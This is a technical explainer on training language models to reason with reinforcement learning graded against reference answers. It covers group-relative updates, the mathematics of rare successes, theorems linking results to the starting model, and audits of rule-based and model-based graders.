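# Training reasoning with a reward model and reference answers, and the limits of the method when answers are scarce and correct solution paths are rare

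## How a reward model trains a language model to reason

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers can train the model to reason by having it attempt a question several times, scoring each attempt against a known correct answer, and adjusting the model so that the high-scoring attempts become more likely. Each attempt contains a chain of thought, the intermediate text the model writes before its final answer. Nobody tells the model what the chain of thought should contain, and it changes only because some chains lead to better scores than others.

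This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions. It belongs to a family usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *What is RLVR?* (Kyars, 2026), a reference book, includes rewards from checkable task outcomes, running code and formal validation. Usage varies somewhat. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, uses "verifiable" to mean "rule-based", while *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the name RLVR when a second language model does the checking. That second model is a reward model, which takes an attempt and outputs a score.

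### The training loop

Each training example pairs a query with a reference answer, the known correct final answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced one source of such queries, GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. In a typical one, Mrs. Lim's cows gave 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 gallons yesterday evening, and 18 gallons fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold all but 24 gallons at $3.50 a gallon. How much did she earn?

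The reference answer is 616. GSM8K also supplies a reference solution, which shows the full working: 50 gallons this morning, 200 in all, 176 sold, $616. The training loop does not need the reference solution, which takes more work to obtain than the answer because a person or a stronger model has to write it out.

The model receives the question without the answer and writes, say, eight attempts. Each attempt, including its chain of thought and final answer, is called a rollout, and the eight rollouts for one query form a group. They differ because the model samples its tokens at random. Suppose three rollouts end at 616. Two don't subtract the 24 unsold gallons and end at 700. Two subtract the 18 gallons from the evening's milk instead of the morning's and end at 665, and one leaves out yesterday evening's milk and ends at 329.

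The reward model then grades each rollout. In the set-up of Su and colleagues, it sees the question, the last line of the rollout and the reference answer, and replies YES or NO. It is told to reply NO whenever the solution is unclear or incomplete. A rollout that ends with "Her revenue was $616.00" scores 1, and one that ends with "$700" scores 0. A variant uses the probability that the reward model assigns to its reply to give a score between 0 and 1. In both cases, the reward model only has to judge whether two short answers agree, without solving the milk problem.

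The average score of this group is 0.375. A rollout's advantage is its score minus this average, which gives 0.625 for each correct rollout and -0.375 for each wrong one (most versions also rescale it). The update changes the model's parameters to make every token in the three correct rollouts a little more probable and every token in the five wrong ones a little less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes the result as a model that grows more like the answers marked correct and less like the others.

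Training then moves to the next query, though in practice each step covers many queries at once. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes training steps of 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts per step. One of the models trained for 10,400 such steps. The number of rollouts per query varies between papers. Su and colleagues sample four, Liu, Zhang and colleagues sample eight in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026), and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, reports 64.

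The rollouts in each step come from the latest version of the model. This is called on-policy learning ("policy" is the field's word for the model being trained). *DeepSeekMath* compares it with continuing to train the model on correct solutions that its original version wrote. The two methods did about equally well early on, but training on fresh samples did clearly better later, when the model had drifted from the version that wrote the old ones.

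If all eight rollouts had failed, every reward would have equaled the average of 0, and the model would have learned nothing from the query. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the same happens when every rollout succeeds, since identical rewards give no direction for the update. Its training procedure therefore discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling until it has enough groups that contain both successes and failures. An all-correct group wastes only computing time, but an all-wrong group is a more serious loss because it occurs on queries the model cannot yet solve.

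### Imitation and learning from scored attempts

The older way to teach a model to reason is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability the model gives to each token in a reference solution. This needs a written solution for every query, but it works even when the model would never have found that solution itself. Learning from scored attempts needs only a reference answer for each query, but a correct solution has to appear among the model's own rollouts.

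*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for preferring scored attempts to imitation. Written reasoning is expensive to collect at scale, and a model that copies people may be limited to their level and never try approaches that people do not use. The second reason is a hypothesis. DeepSeek trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with no imitation stage, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is good evidence that a strong starting model can do without imitation, but it does not show that imitation would have held the model back.

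Su and colleagues compared training a model to reproduce reference answers with using such answers to grade its responses. Their starting model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 43.4% on school mathematics questions. Fine-tuning it to reproduce the reference answers, with no reasoning in between, raised the score to 45.7%. Reinforcement learning with a reward model that graded responses against the same kind of answers raised it to 63.0%. On college-level questions from many subjects, fine-tuning produced a larger gain than in mathematics, from 15.0% to 23.1%, but the best reinforcement learning run reached 31.2%. The results show that short reference answers are more useful for grading than as text to copy. They provide little evidence about imitation of full worked solutions, since the data contained none.

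### Outcome rewards and step-by-step rewards

An outcome reward scores only the final answer, and every token in the rollout shares it, whether or not that token helped. In the milk example, a rollout might compute 68 minus 18 as 60, then add 68, 82 and 60 and get 200. The two errors cancel, so the rollout still reaches the correct answer of 616, and the update reinforces both errors. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. For hard queries, it matters as much that correct steps earn no credit when the final answer is wrong. The rollout that ended at 700 had everything right except one subtraction, yet it scored no better than the one that ended at 329.

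A process reward scores each step of the chain separately. It could distinguish those two failures, and so could give the model something to learn from even when no rollout in the group succeeds. *DeepSeekMath* reports better results with step scores than with outcome scores on two benchmarks, for a model of 1.3 billion parameters. Reliable step scores are hard to get, however. Liu and colleagues call the cost of annotating steps prohibitive, and *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a well-known set of step annotations by trained annotators. Most work on RLVR still uses outcome rewards.

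### Three kinds of grader

A rule-based verifier is a program that checks an answer by fixed rules, such as comparing strings, running unit tests on code or passing a proof to a proof checker. It takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same input. But a strict string match that accepts "616" will reject "six hundred and sixteen dollars", and many answers have no standard form at all. In the exam questions that Su and colleagues analysed, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the questions across subjects had a single numerical answer that rules could check.

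A reward model with a reference answer can handle variation in wording. One philosophy question used by Su and colleagues quotes Laozi on the sage who knows the world without leaving home, and asks what the view amounts to. The reference answer is that it "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". A student could word that in many ways, and a language model can recognise most of them. Su and colleagues argue that comparing an answer with a reference is usually easier than judging it without one, which they consider as hard as finding the first mistake in it.

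How much the reward model has to judge depends on its instructions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a grading prompt in which the reference answer is only added context and the task is to evaluate the entire response. The score can therefore depend more on the reward model's own judgment than it would if the model only compared the final answer with the reference.

A reward model without a reference answer is given only the question and the response. It must score the response using its general knowledge, or what it learned from examples of responses that people or other models preferred. Developers use such reward models for requests like "write a friendly letter", which have no single correct answer.

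### Early history

The first of these graders for school mathematics was used to choose among a model's solutions, not to train the model. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, labelled each solely by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For a new problem, they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This improved results about as much as making the model thirty times larger. *V-STaR* (2024) classes the verifier as an outcome-supervised reward model. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on its own reasoning. The model wrote reasoning for each question, and they fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeated the process. On a test of common-sense questions, a model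 with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. The process stalled because problems the model failed to solve gave it no training signal, a limit that recurs in later work. To get around this, they showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on the result as though the model had found it unaided.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced the group-based update in 2024 under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Earlier methods used a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computing time. Lambert dates a large improvement in performance to the end of 2024 and through 2025, when developers released reasoning models that were trained extensively with RLVR and wrote long chains of thought before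 answering. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, described this kind of training with GRPO in detail.

### Two conditions and a claim about their limits

The loop works only if the grader can distinguish good rollouts from bad ones and the model sometimes produces good ones.

The first depends on the reference answer as well as on the reward model. Cobbe and colleagues print another GSM8K problem as an example, about a party with 36 cans of soda. Three guests drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five, for a total of 22, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds a stray 3 to get 25, so its final answer is 11. A model that reasons correctly and answers 14 scores 0. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, but these are grade-school arithmetic problems with human quality control.

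The second condition concerns the success rate, the probability that a single rollout for a given query is correct. At a success rate of one in a thousand, about one in 125 groups of eight rollouts contains a correct one. Researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. A query is hard if the starting model, the model before reinforcement learning, has a success rate close to zero even over many samples.

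Developers choose their data with both conditions in mind. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba trained a family of models. To prepare the model for reinforcement learning, the team filtered out queries that were not easily verifiable. For the reinforcement learning, it collected 3,995 queries with verifiers that were as challenging as possible but still learnable for the model. Success on such data is weak evidence that the method would work on queries the filter would have removed.

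The claim is that the method fails when a developer has neither a reliable way to grade answers nor a model capable enough to produce good ones. A developer with a sound grader and a weak model can generate more samples, and one with a capable model but no reference answers can pay experts to grade some of the output. With neither, more samples do not help, because nobody can identify a good one. Training may also reinforce errors. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and the grader is accurate, the update changes nothing, but if the grader mistakenly passes one, that rollout scores above the rest and the update reinforces it. This seems most likely on complex tasks with an implicit signal, such as choosing a company's strategy. Nobody can write down the right answer, the evidence of success comes years later and is mixed with the effects of much else, and a first attempt is seldom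 good.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Mathematical analysis can show how quickly the training signal shrinks as success becomes rare, given assumptions about the algorithm. Audits of reward models measure how often they misjudge answers whose correctness is known. Controlled tasks let experimenters start from a success rate that is truly zero. Comparing trained models with their starting points, by pass@k at large k, can show whether training added solutions or only made existing ones more frequent, though a finite number of samples cannot distinguish a very rare solution from an absent one. Training experiments test particular remedies, mostly on small models. Frontier systems show what is possible at the largest scale, but their developers publish only part of their training methods, so it is often hard to tell which ingredient produced the results.

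## What the mathematics says about easy and rare solution paths

How much a model can learn from a query depends on how often it already answers that query correctly. For a single query, a few lines of algebra give the exact relation. For many queries trained together, the relation depends on what the queries have in common, and theorists who make different assumptions about this overlap reach different conclusions.

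### The policy gradient for one query

For a given query, a grader scores a correct rollout 1 and a wrong one 0. The model gives each possible rollout y a probability π(y), which depends on the model's parameters, and the success rate p is the sum of π(y) over all correct rollouts. The update should move the parameters in the direction that raises p fastest, which is the gradient of p, written ∇p.

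The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so ∇p is the sum of ∇π(y) over the correct rollouts. There are far too many possible rollouts to add up, but a rule of calculus helps: ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y). After that substitution each term carries its own probability as a weight, and the sum becomes an average over rollouts that the model itself samples:

∇p = average of r(y) × ∇log π(y)

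Here r(y) is the score and ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes rollout y more probable. A developer can estimate this average from a handful of samples. The probability of a rollout is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the same score weights every token's term. Williams published this estimator in 1992 as REINFORCE.

One more step makes the role of p visible. The probabilities of all rollouts always add up to 1, so ∇log π(y) averages to zero over everything the model might write. Subtracting a constant from every score therefore leaves the average unchanged, though it can reduce the noise in an estimate. If the constant is p itself, the average splits into two parts:

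∇p = p(1 − p) × (D_correct − D_wrong)

D_correct is the average of ∇log π(y) over correct rollouts, and D_wrong is the average over wrong ones. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.001 when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. So this factor in the exact gradient, which a developer could compute only with unlimited samples, is about 250 times smaller on the harder query. The gradient also depends on the difference between D_correct and D_wrong. If correct rollouts are correct by luck and otherwise resemble the wrong ones, the two averages nearly cancel, and the gradient is tiny even at p = 0.5.

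### The group-relative advantage

GRPO subtracts the group mean in place of p and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With 1 correct rollout out of 8, the values are +2.65 and −0.38. With none correct, every advantage is zero (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero).

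A correct rollout therefore gets a larger advantage the rarer it is. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) points out that this advantage grows without limit as the success rate falls, and for that reason the paper leaves out the division by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, however, the advantage cannot exceed 2.65, because the rarest possible success is one in eight. If no rollout succeeds, the signal vanishes. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a gate and shows that the average squared advantage is close to 1 in any group with mixed results and exactly 0 in a group where all rollouts score the same.

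### How often a group carries a signal

If the rollouts are independent, the chance that all G of them succeed is p^G and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 64 | Rollouts sampled per mixed group, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 8 |
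| 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 104 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 1,004 |

When p is small, a group of G rollouts has roughly a G × p chance of being mixed. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but a developer still has to sample about the same number of rollouts for each mixed group. At p = 0.001, that number is about a thousand, whether the rollouts come in groups of 8 or 64.

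Liao and colleagues attribute the all-wrong group to finite sampling, because the gradient estimated from a few rollouts is zero even though the true gradient need not be. This is right as long as the success rate p is above zero, since more sampling will then eventually produce a success, after about 1/p rollouts on average. If p = 0, no amount of sampling will produce one. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same point to methods that give hard queries more rollouts or filter out uniform groups. These methods use the existing signal better, but they cannot create one where the success rate is effectively zero. All three papers instead raise p during training by giving the model hints or the opening of a solution.

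### Why long tasks have low success rates

Suppose a solution takes 40 decisions, the model makes each one correctly with probability 0.9, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The success rate is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. With 100 decisions it is about 0.003%, and about one in 4,700 groups of eight rollouts would contain a correct one.

This is too pessimistic for a model that corrects its mistakes, and too optimistic if a few decisions are much harder than the rest, since a single decision with a success probability of 0.001 makes the whole task hard.

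If the reliability of each decision rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the success rate on 100 decisions rises from 0.003% to 37%. A modest improvement in single steps can therefore make a query learnable even if the model almost never solves it now, provided the improvement comes from something other than that query.

### Giving rare successes more weight

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate, p, over queries. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes maximising the average of log p instead, which is the usual objective when developers train a model to classify images or predict text. The gradient of log p is ∇p divided by p, so a query with a success rate of 1% gets a hundred times the weight it has in ordinary reinforcement learning. A rise in p from 0.001 to 0.002 increases the new objective as much as a rise from 0.4 to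 0.8.

The logarithm has a useful expansion:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + ...]

Each power (1 − p)^k is the chance that k rollouts all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. The gradient of log p is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term and drops the later ones, which matter most when success is rare.

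A finite group of rollouts is not enough to estimate the whole series. Tajwar and colleagues average ∇log π(y) over only the successful rollouts, and they prove that with N rollouts this estimator matches the first N terms on average. The change takes one line in their training code. They subtract the group mean from each score and divide the result by the mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +3 and each incorrect one gets −1.

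GRPO falls between the two objectives. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), it maximises a monotone rescaling of the success probability, meaning a quantity that goes up whenever p goes up but values gains differently at different levels of p. The formulas in the two papers give the weight by which each method multiplies ∇p, on average over many groups:

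| Success rate p | Plain success rate | GRPO, 8 rollouts | Logarithm, 8 rollouts | Logarithm, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 1,000 |

The exact logarithm would give each query a weight of 1/p, which cancels the shrinking factor p in the gradient, so a hard query would affect the model about as strongly as an easy one. With eight rollouts, however, the weight never exceeds 8. A query at p = 0.001 gets close to its full weight of 1,000 only if the developer samples thousands of rollouts for it.

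Tajwar and colleagues tested the difference on ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 categories, where an untrained model guesses correctly about once in a thousand attempts. They scored a guess 1 if it matched the label and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 guesses per image. Their method learned from the same rare successes, and with enough guesses per image its results closely tracked those of ordinary supervised training on the labels. So when successes are rare but do occur, the choice of weights can determine whether training works.

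At p = 0 the choice makes no difference. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which gives no usable direction for the update, and the estimator has no successful rollouts to average over. Tajwar and colleagues set the update to zero in that case, as GRPO does.

### Theorems that tie training to the starting model

The gradient formula describes only one step. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) works out the effect of many steps by solving an idealised version of GRPO in which each round of optimisation is exact and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. After each round, a rollout's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by one factor if the rollout is correct and another if it is wrong. Suppose the reference model solves a query by one method with probability 0.9% and by a second method with probability 0.1%. Training can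 raise the total from 1% to nearly 100%, but the first method stays nine times as common as the second, and any method with probability 0 under the reference model stays at 0.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, prove a general version of that last point. Their theorem covers on-policy training with the standard updates, and the proof goes by induction:

1. Training begins with the probabilities of the starting model.
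2. A correct solution with probability zero never appears among the rollouts.
3. A solution that never appears contributes nothing to the gradient.
4. Its probability is therefore still zero after the update, and the same holds for every later update.

It follows that pass@k for the trained model cannot exceed that of the starting model as k grows without limit.

Taken literally, the theorem applies to almost no language model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's final layer gives every token a positive probability, so no solution has a probability of exactly zero. The fourth step is also weaker than it looks, because a solution that contributes nothing to the gradient can still become more probable when updates from other rollouts change parameters it depends on.

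Wu and colleagues therefore add a second theorem about solutions too rare to appear in practice. If the model never samples a solution, that solution's probability can rise only when training lowers the probability of wrong tokens and the freed probability spreads over the others. After K updates with step size η, the probability of a T-token solution of this kind has grown by at most a factor of e^(2ηTK). They conclude that a negligible probability stays negligible. This holds in the limit where the starting probability shrinks to zero while everything else stays fixed. But for 1,000 tokens, 1,000 updates and a step size of 0.001, the factor is e^2,000, so the bound is of little use for a solution whose starting probability is, say, one in a million. The proof also adjusts the token probabilities at each position directly, so it does not cover updates on one query that change the answer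 to another.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much work learning takes rather than whether it is possible. They measure the starting model by its coverage coefficient. For each response, they divide the probability that the best attainable model gives it by the probability that the starting model gives it, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. This is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the starting model to get a good one by chance. For the task with 100 decisions, it would be about 38,000.

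They then distinguish the number of responses that someone must grade from the number that the model must generate. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative responses needs only a moderate number of grades, even if the starting model has poor coverage. But in their framework, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal model without generating at least about as many responses as the coverage coefficient, unless the penalty for drift is so strong that the best attainable model stays close to the starting one. Deliberate exploration therefore helps when grading is scarce, but it does not remove the need to generate many responses when correct solutions are rare.

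The minimum computation needed is lower if the algorithm can explore one step at a time. Foster and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, it then depends on how well the starting model covers each next token instead of the whole response. In the task with 100 decisions, the starting model covers every decision well because it makes each one correctly nine times out of ten.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, find a similar divide for policy-gradient training itself. They train only the last layer of the model, and each query has one correct response of N tokens from a vocabulary of k. If the starting model gives the correct response a probability α, their version of the policy gradient reaches an error of ε on such queries after a number of graded attempts that grows as 1/α + 1/ε. On a query where the starting model does no better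 than chance, α is 1/k^N, which is one in 10^20 for a 20-token response from a vocabulary of 10.

The number of graded attempts needed to train on a set of queries depends on the queries where the starting model is weakest. Suppose the model starts at chance on 20% of them. Reducing the average error to 25% is feasible because the model can learn the other queries without improving on these. Getting below 20% may take a number of graded attempts that grows exponentially with N. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no other algorithm with the same outcome rewards can do much better in the worst case.

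A process reward that checks each token as the model writes it removes this barrier. The worst case then grows as N × k instead of k^N, which is 200 instead of 10^20 in the example. However, such a reward requires far more than a reference answer.

### Theorems in which easy queries open up hard ones

The results above and the more hopeful ones below differ in one assumption, which is whether learning on one query changes the success rate on another. Wu and colleagues' proof considers a single query. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu let queries share parameters, but their lower bounds are for the worst-case data their assumptions allow, where practice on easy queries need not help with hard ones. If the same procedure solves both easy and hard queries, training on the easy ones can raise p on a hard query while the model is still failing it.

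How much training on short tasks helps with longer ones depends on the difference in length. Suppose success depends only on the reliability of each step. A model that solves short tasks with probability s then solves tasks R times as long with probability s^R. If the longer tasks are twice as long, a 50% success rate on the short tasks gives 25% on the longer ones, so groups of attempts at the longer tasks start to include both successes and failures while the model is still learning a lot from the short ones. If they are 100 times as long, a 90% success rate on the short tasks gives only 0.003%. The short-task rate would have to reach 99% before the long-task rate reached 37%, and by then only 8% of groups of eight attempts at the short tasks would contain a failure to learn from.

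*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that something like this happens in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The network is given a starting state and a list of L changes, and must work out the final state. It can already apply any single change, but it hasn't learned which change to apply next. It gets a reward only if its final state is correct.

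On short tasks, policy-gradient training succeeds in a reasonable number of steps. On tasks well beyond a critical length, the untrained network is right only by lucky guessing, about once in d attempts, where d is the number of possible states, and the gradient is exponentially small in the task length L. With 60 states, about 13% of groups of eight attempts would contain a lucky guess, and the update would reinforce a chain of steps that has nothing to do with the solution. The formula for mixed groups gives the chance of getting some signal, but it doesn't measure whether that signal is useful. Supervised training that shows the network each intermediate state does not have this problem.

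Huang and colleagues then mix tasks of different lengths, each R times as long as the one before, without scheduling them by length. The same internal weights select the next change at every length, so practice on short tasks also improves the long ones. If R is a moderate constant, the training signal passes smoothly from each length to the next. If R is large, the model masters one length, then has almost no success on the next for a long time before improving rapidly. They call the smooth case a relay and the whole effect an implicit curriculum. They also trained models to multiply two numbers with equally many digits. When the digit counts in the mixture were closely spaced, the models progressed steadily from easy to hard problems. When the counts were widely spaced, the harder problems remained unsolved for long periods, in some cases for the whole run.

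*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves both halves of the argument for another task. Each query gives two separate chains of n points, in scrambled order, and a starting point on one of them. The model must name the last point of that chain. It starts training slightly biased toward stepping forward along a chain, with a fixed chance of jumping to the other one.

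If some fixed share of the training queries start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to step forward reliably in a time that grows with the square of n, and this skill carries over to starting points at any distance. The proof also requires that no queries start at intermediate distances, but in experiments training succeeded with such queries included. If every query starts far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

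Training fails in the second case because whether the model is right does not depend on whether it followed the chain. Successes are not scarce, since there are only two possible answers and a model that wanders at random is right about half the time, so 99% of groups of eight would have mixed results. A lack of samples is not the cause either, because the theorem assumes exact gradients. Liao and colleagues' finite-sampling explanation of hard queries therefore covers only some of them. On others the objective itself is nearly flat, and no number of rollouts would help much.

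Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters. The queries were systems of arithmetic equations, graded by complexity, and the test used complexity 15:

| Complexity of the training queries | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mix of 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Even mix of 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on the easier mix did far better on the hardest problems than the model trained only on those problems, although it had never seen one in training. Greater variety in the data does not explain the gain, because including simple queries still helped substantially in a further comparison that fixed the number of complexity levels and the share of the hardest queries. Training on very simple queries alone failed, however. The model trained only on hard queries still got about half of them right,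 so the experiment shows that easier queries help with hard ones, but not that they enable a model to solve queries it would otherwise never solve.

Both theories concern tasks that repeat one operation many times, such as long multiplication and much of school algebra, which is the most favourable case for transfer. A problem that depends on an idea no easier problem uses is closer to the case that Wu and colleagues analyse, because practice on other problems doesn't help with the decisive step. An implicit curriculum also needs a grader that works at every level of difficulty. A developer who has reference answers only for the easy queries can still hope for the kind of transfer that the mix of 1 to 10 produced, but cannot train on the harder levels once the model begins to solve them.

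## How well reward models grade against reference answers

The formulas for the training signal assumed a grader that scores every correct rollout 1 and every wrong one 0. Real graders reject some correct answers (false negatives) and accept some wrong ones (false positives), even when a good reference answer exists. Rule-based graders mostly make false negatives, while language models are more prone to false positives. Audits usually report recall, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

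### Agreement between graders that see a reference

Rules could check only about half of the exam questions that Su and colleagues used. Their school mathematics answers average 34 words at elementary level and 54 at high-school level, compared with one word in GSM8K. Many of these answers mix in explanations or cover several sub-questions. The college questions come from ExamQA, a multiple-choice collection covering at least 48 subjects, and Su and colleagues removed the wrong options.

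To see whether language models could grade such answers, they compared the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters, with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two models reached a kappa above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 on the college questions. If two graders each pass half of all answers, they would agree half the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.88 means they agree on 94%. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from the 72B model made little difference, so the later experiments use one verdict per response.

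Graders agree more easily when they have a reference answer because they only have to compare two final answers. Without one, they have to find errors themselves, which gets harder as solutions get longer and more difficult. The difficulty of comparing answers depends mainly on their form, and the comparison is trivial for whole numbers but can be hard for long formulas.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference helps small models choose the better of two responses. On reasoning tasks, a reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the accuracy of a judge with 4 billion parameters from 77.1% to 85.7%. A judge with 0.6 billion parameters stayed at about 50%, which is chance level. Without a reference, the larger judge reached 96.1% when it could reason before giving its verdict, so a capable grader may gain more from reasoning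 than from a reference. Because a model wrote the references, some may be wrong, and the result probably understates how much verified answers would help.

### Soft scores and a smaller grader

The binary reward in the experiments of Su and colleagues is the grader's verdict, 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. The soft reward uses the probability π that the grader assigns to that verdict:

- If the verdict is 1, the reward is π(1).
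- If the verdict is 0, the reward is 1 − π(0).
- If the output is anything else, the reward is 0.

A verdict of "correct" with probability 0.9 scores 0.9, and a verdict of "wrong" with probability 0.7 scores 0.3, so rollouts with the same verdict can get different scores. A method that compares rollouts within a group would therefore produce an update even from a group of eight rejected answers, based only on how confident the grader was in each rejection.

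Running a 72B grader on every rollout takes a lot of compute, but an off-the-shelf 7B grader gave worse results, with the trained model reaching 58.8% in mathematics instead of 62.7%. Su and colleagues therefore trained a 7B grader to imitate the large one. They ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions with four rollouts each, had the 72B model grade every rollout, and fine-tuned the 7B model on the resulting 160,000 verdicts. Because the policy improved during training, these examples vary in quality and formatting, as they would in a real training run.

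They then used each kind of reward to train a 7B model that scored 43.4% in mathematics and 15.0% on the college questions before training. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts for the same query.

| Reward | Mathematics, REINFORCE | College, REINFORCE | Mathematics, RLOO | College, RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, binary | 57.2% | 24.2% | 58.5% | 26.3% |
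| Rules, soft | 41.7% | 20.3% | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| 72B grader, binary | 62.7% | 26.6% | 61.6% | 28.4% |
| 72B grader, soft | 62.3% | 30.3% | 62.4% | 30.6% |
| 7B grader, binary | 62.5% | 27.3% | 63.0% | 28.1% |
| 7B grader, soft | 62.2% | 31.2% | 62.9% | 30.0% |

The binary rule passes a response if it contains the text of the reference answer. The soft rule scores word overlap, so it penalises a correct answer for every extra word. Both model graders did better than either rule, and the 7B grader did about as well as its 72B teacher. Soft scores from a model made little difference in mathematics, where the grader is nearly always confident, and added two to four points on the college questions. The gain on college questions did not hold with a third algorithm, REINFORCE++, where soft scores from the 72B grader lowered the result from 30.3% to 28.8%.

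The gap between rule-based and model-based grading widened with more training data. With rule-based grading, accuracy in mathematics rose to 63.1% at 60,000 training examples, then fell to 51.7% at 100,000, while college accuracy fell steadily from 26.2% to 16.9%, almost back to the starting model's level. With the 7B grader, accuracy kept improving in both, reaching 65.0% in mathematics and 35.0% in college subjects. Su and colleagues do not identify the cause of the decline. A plausible explanation is that a rule that rejects many correct answers trains the model away from them, and that this effect builds up over training.

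### Correct answers that rules reject

The containment rule is crude, and most mathematical training uses better rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, audited three widely used rule-based verifiers. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label the answers. Two people checked 1,000 examples, including some from a fifth dataset of general science questions, and their labels agreed with GPT-4o's with a kappa of 0.93.

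Precision was close to perfect, at 98% or more. If a rule accepts an answer, the answer almost certainly matches the reference. Recall was lower, as these figures for the answers of a strong 32B reasoning model show:

| Rule-based verifier | Four mathematics datasets, average | Hardest of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math (interprets formulas) | 92% | 86% | 58% |
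| Hugging Face (interprets formulas) | 93% | 88% | 47% |

One rejected answer was 45° where the reference was π/4. Another was n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference was the equivalent binomial coefficient, n choose 4. Recall was lower for stronger models because they solve more of the questions whose answers have a complicated form. A rule that grades well enough at the start of training may therefore become less accurate as the model improves.

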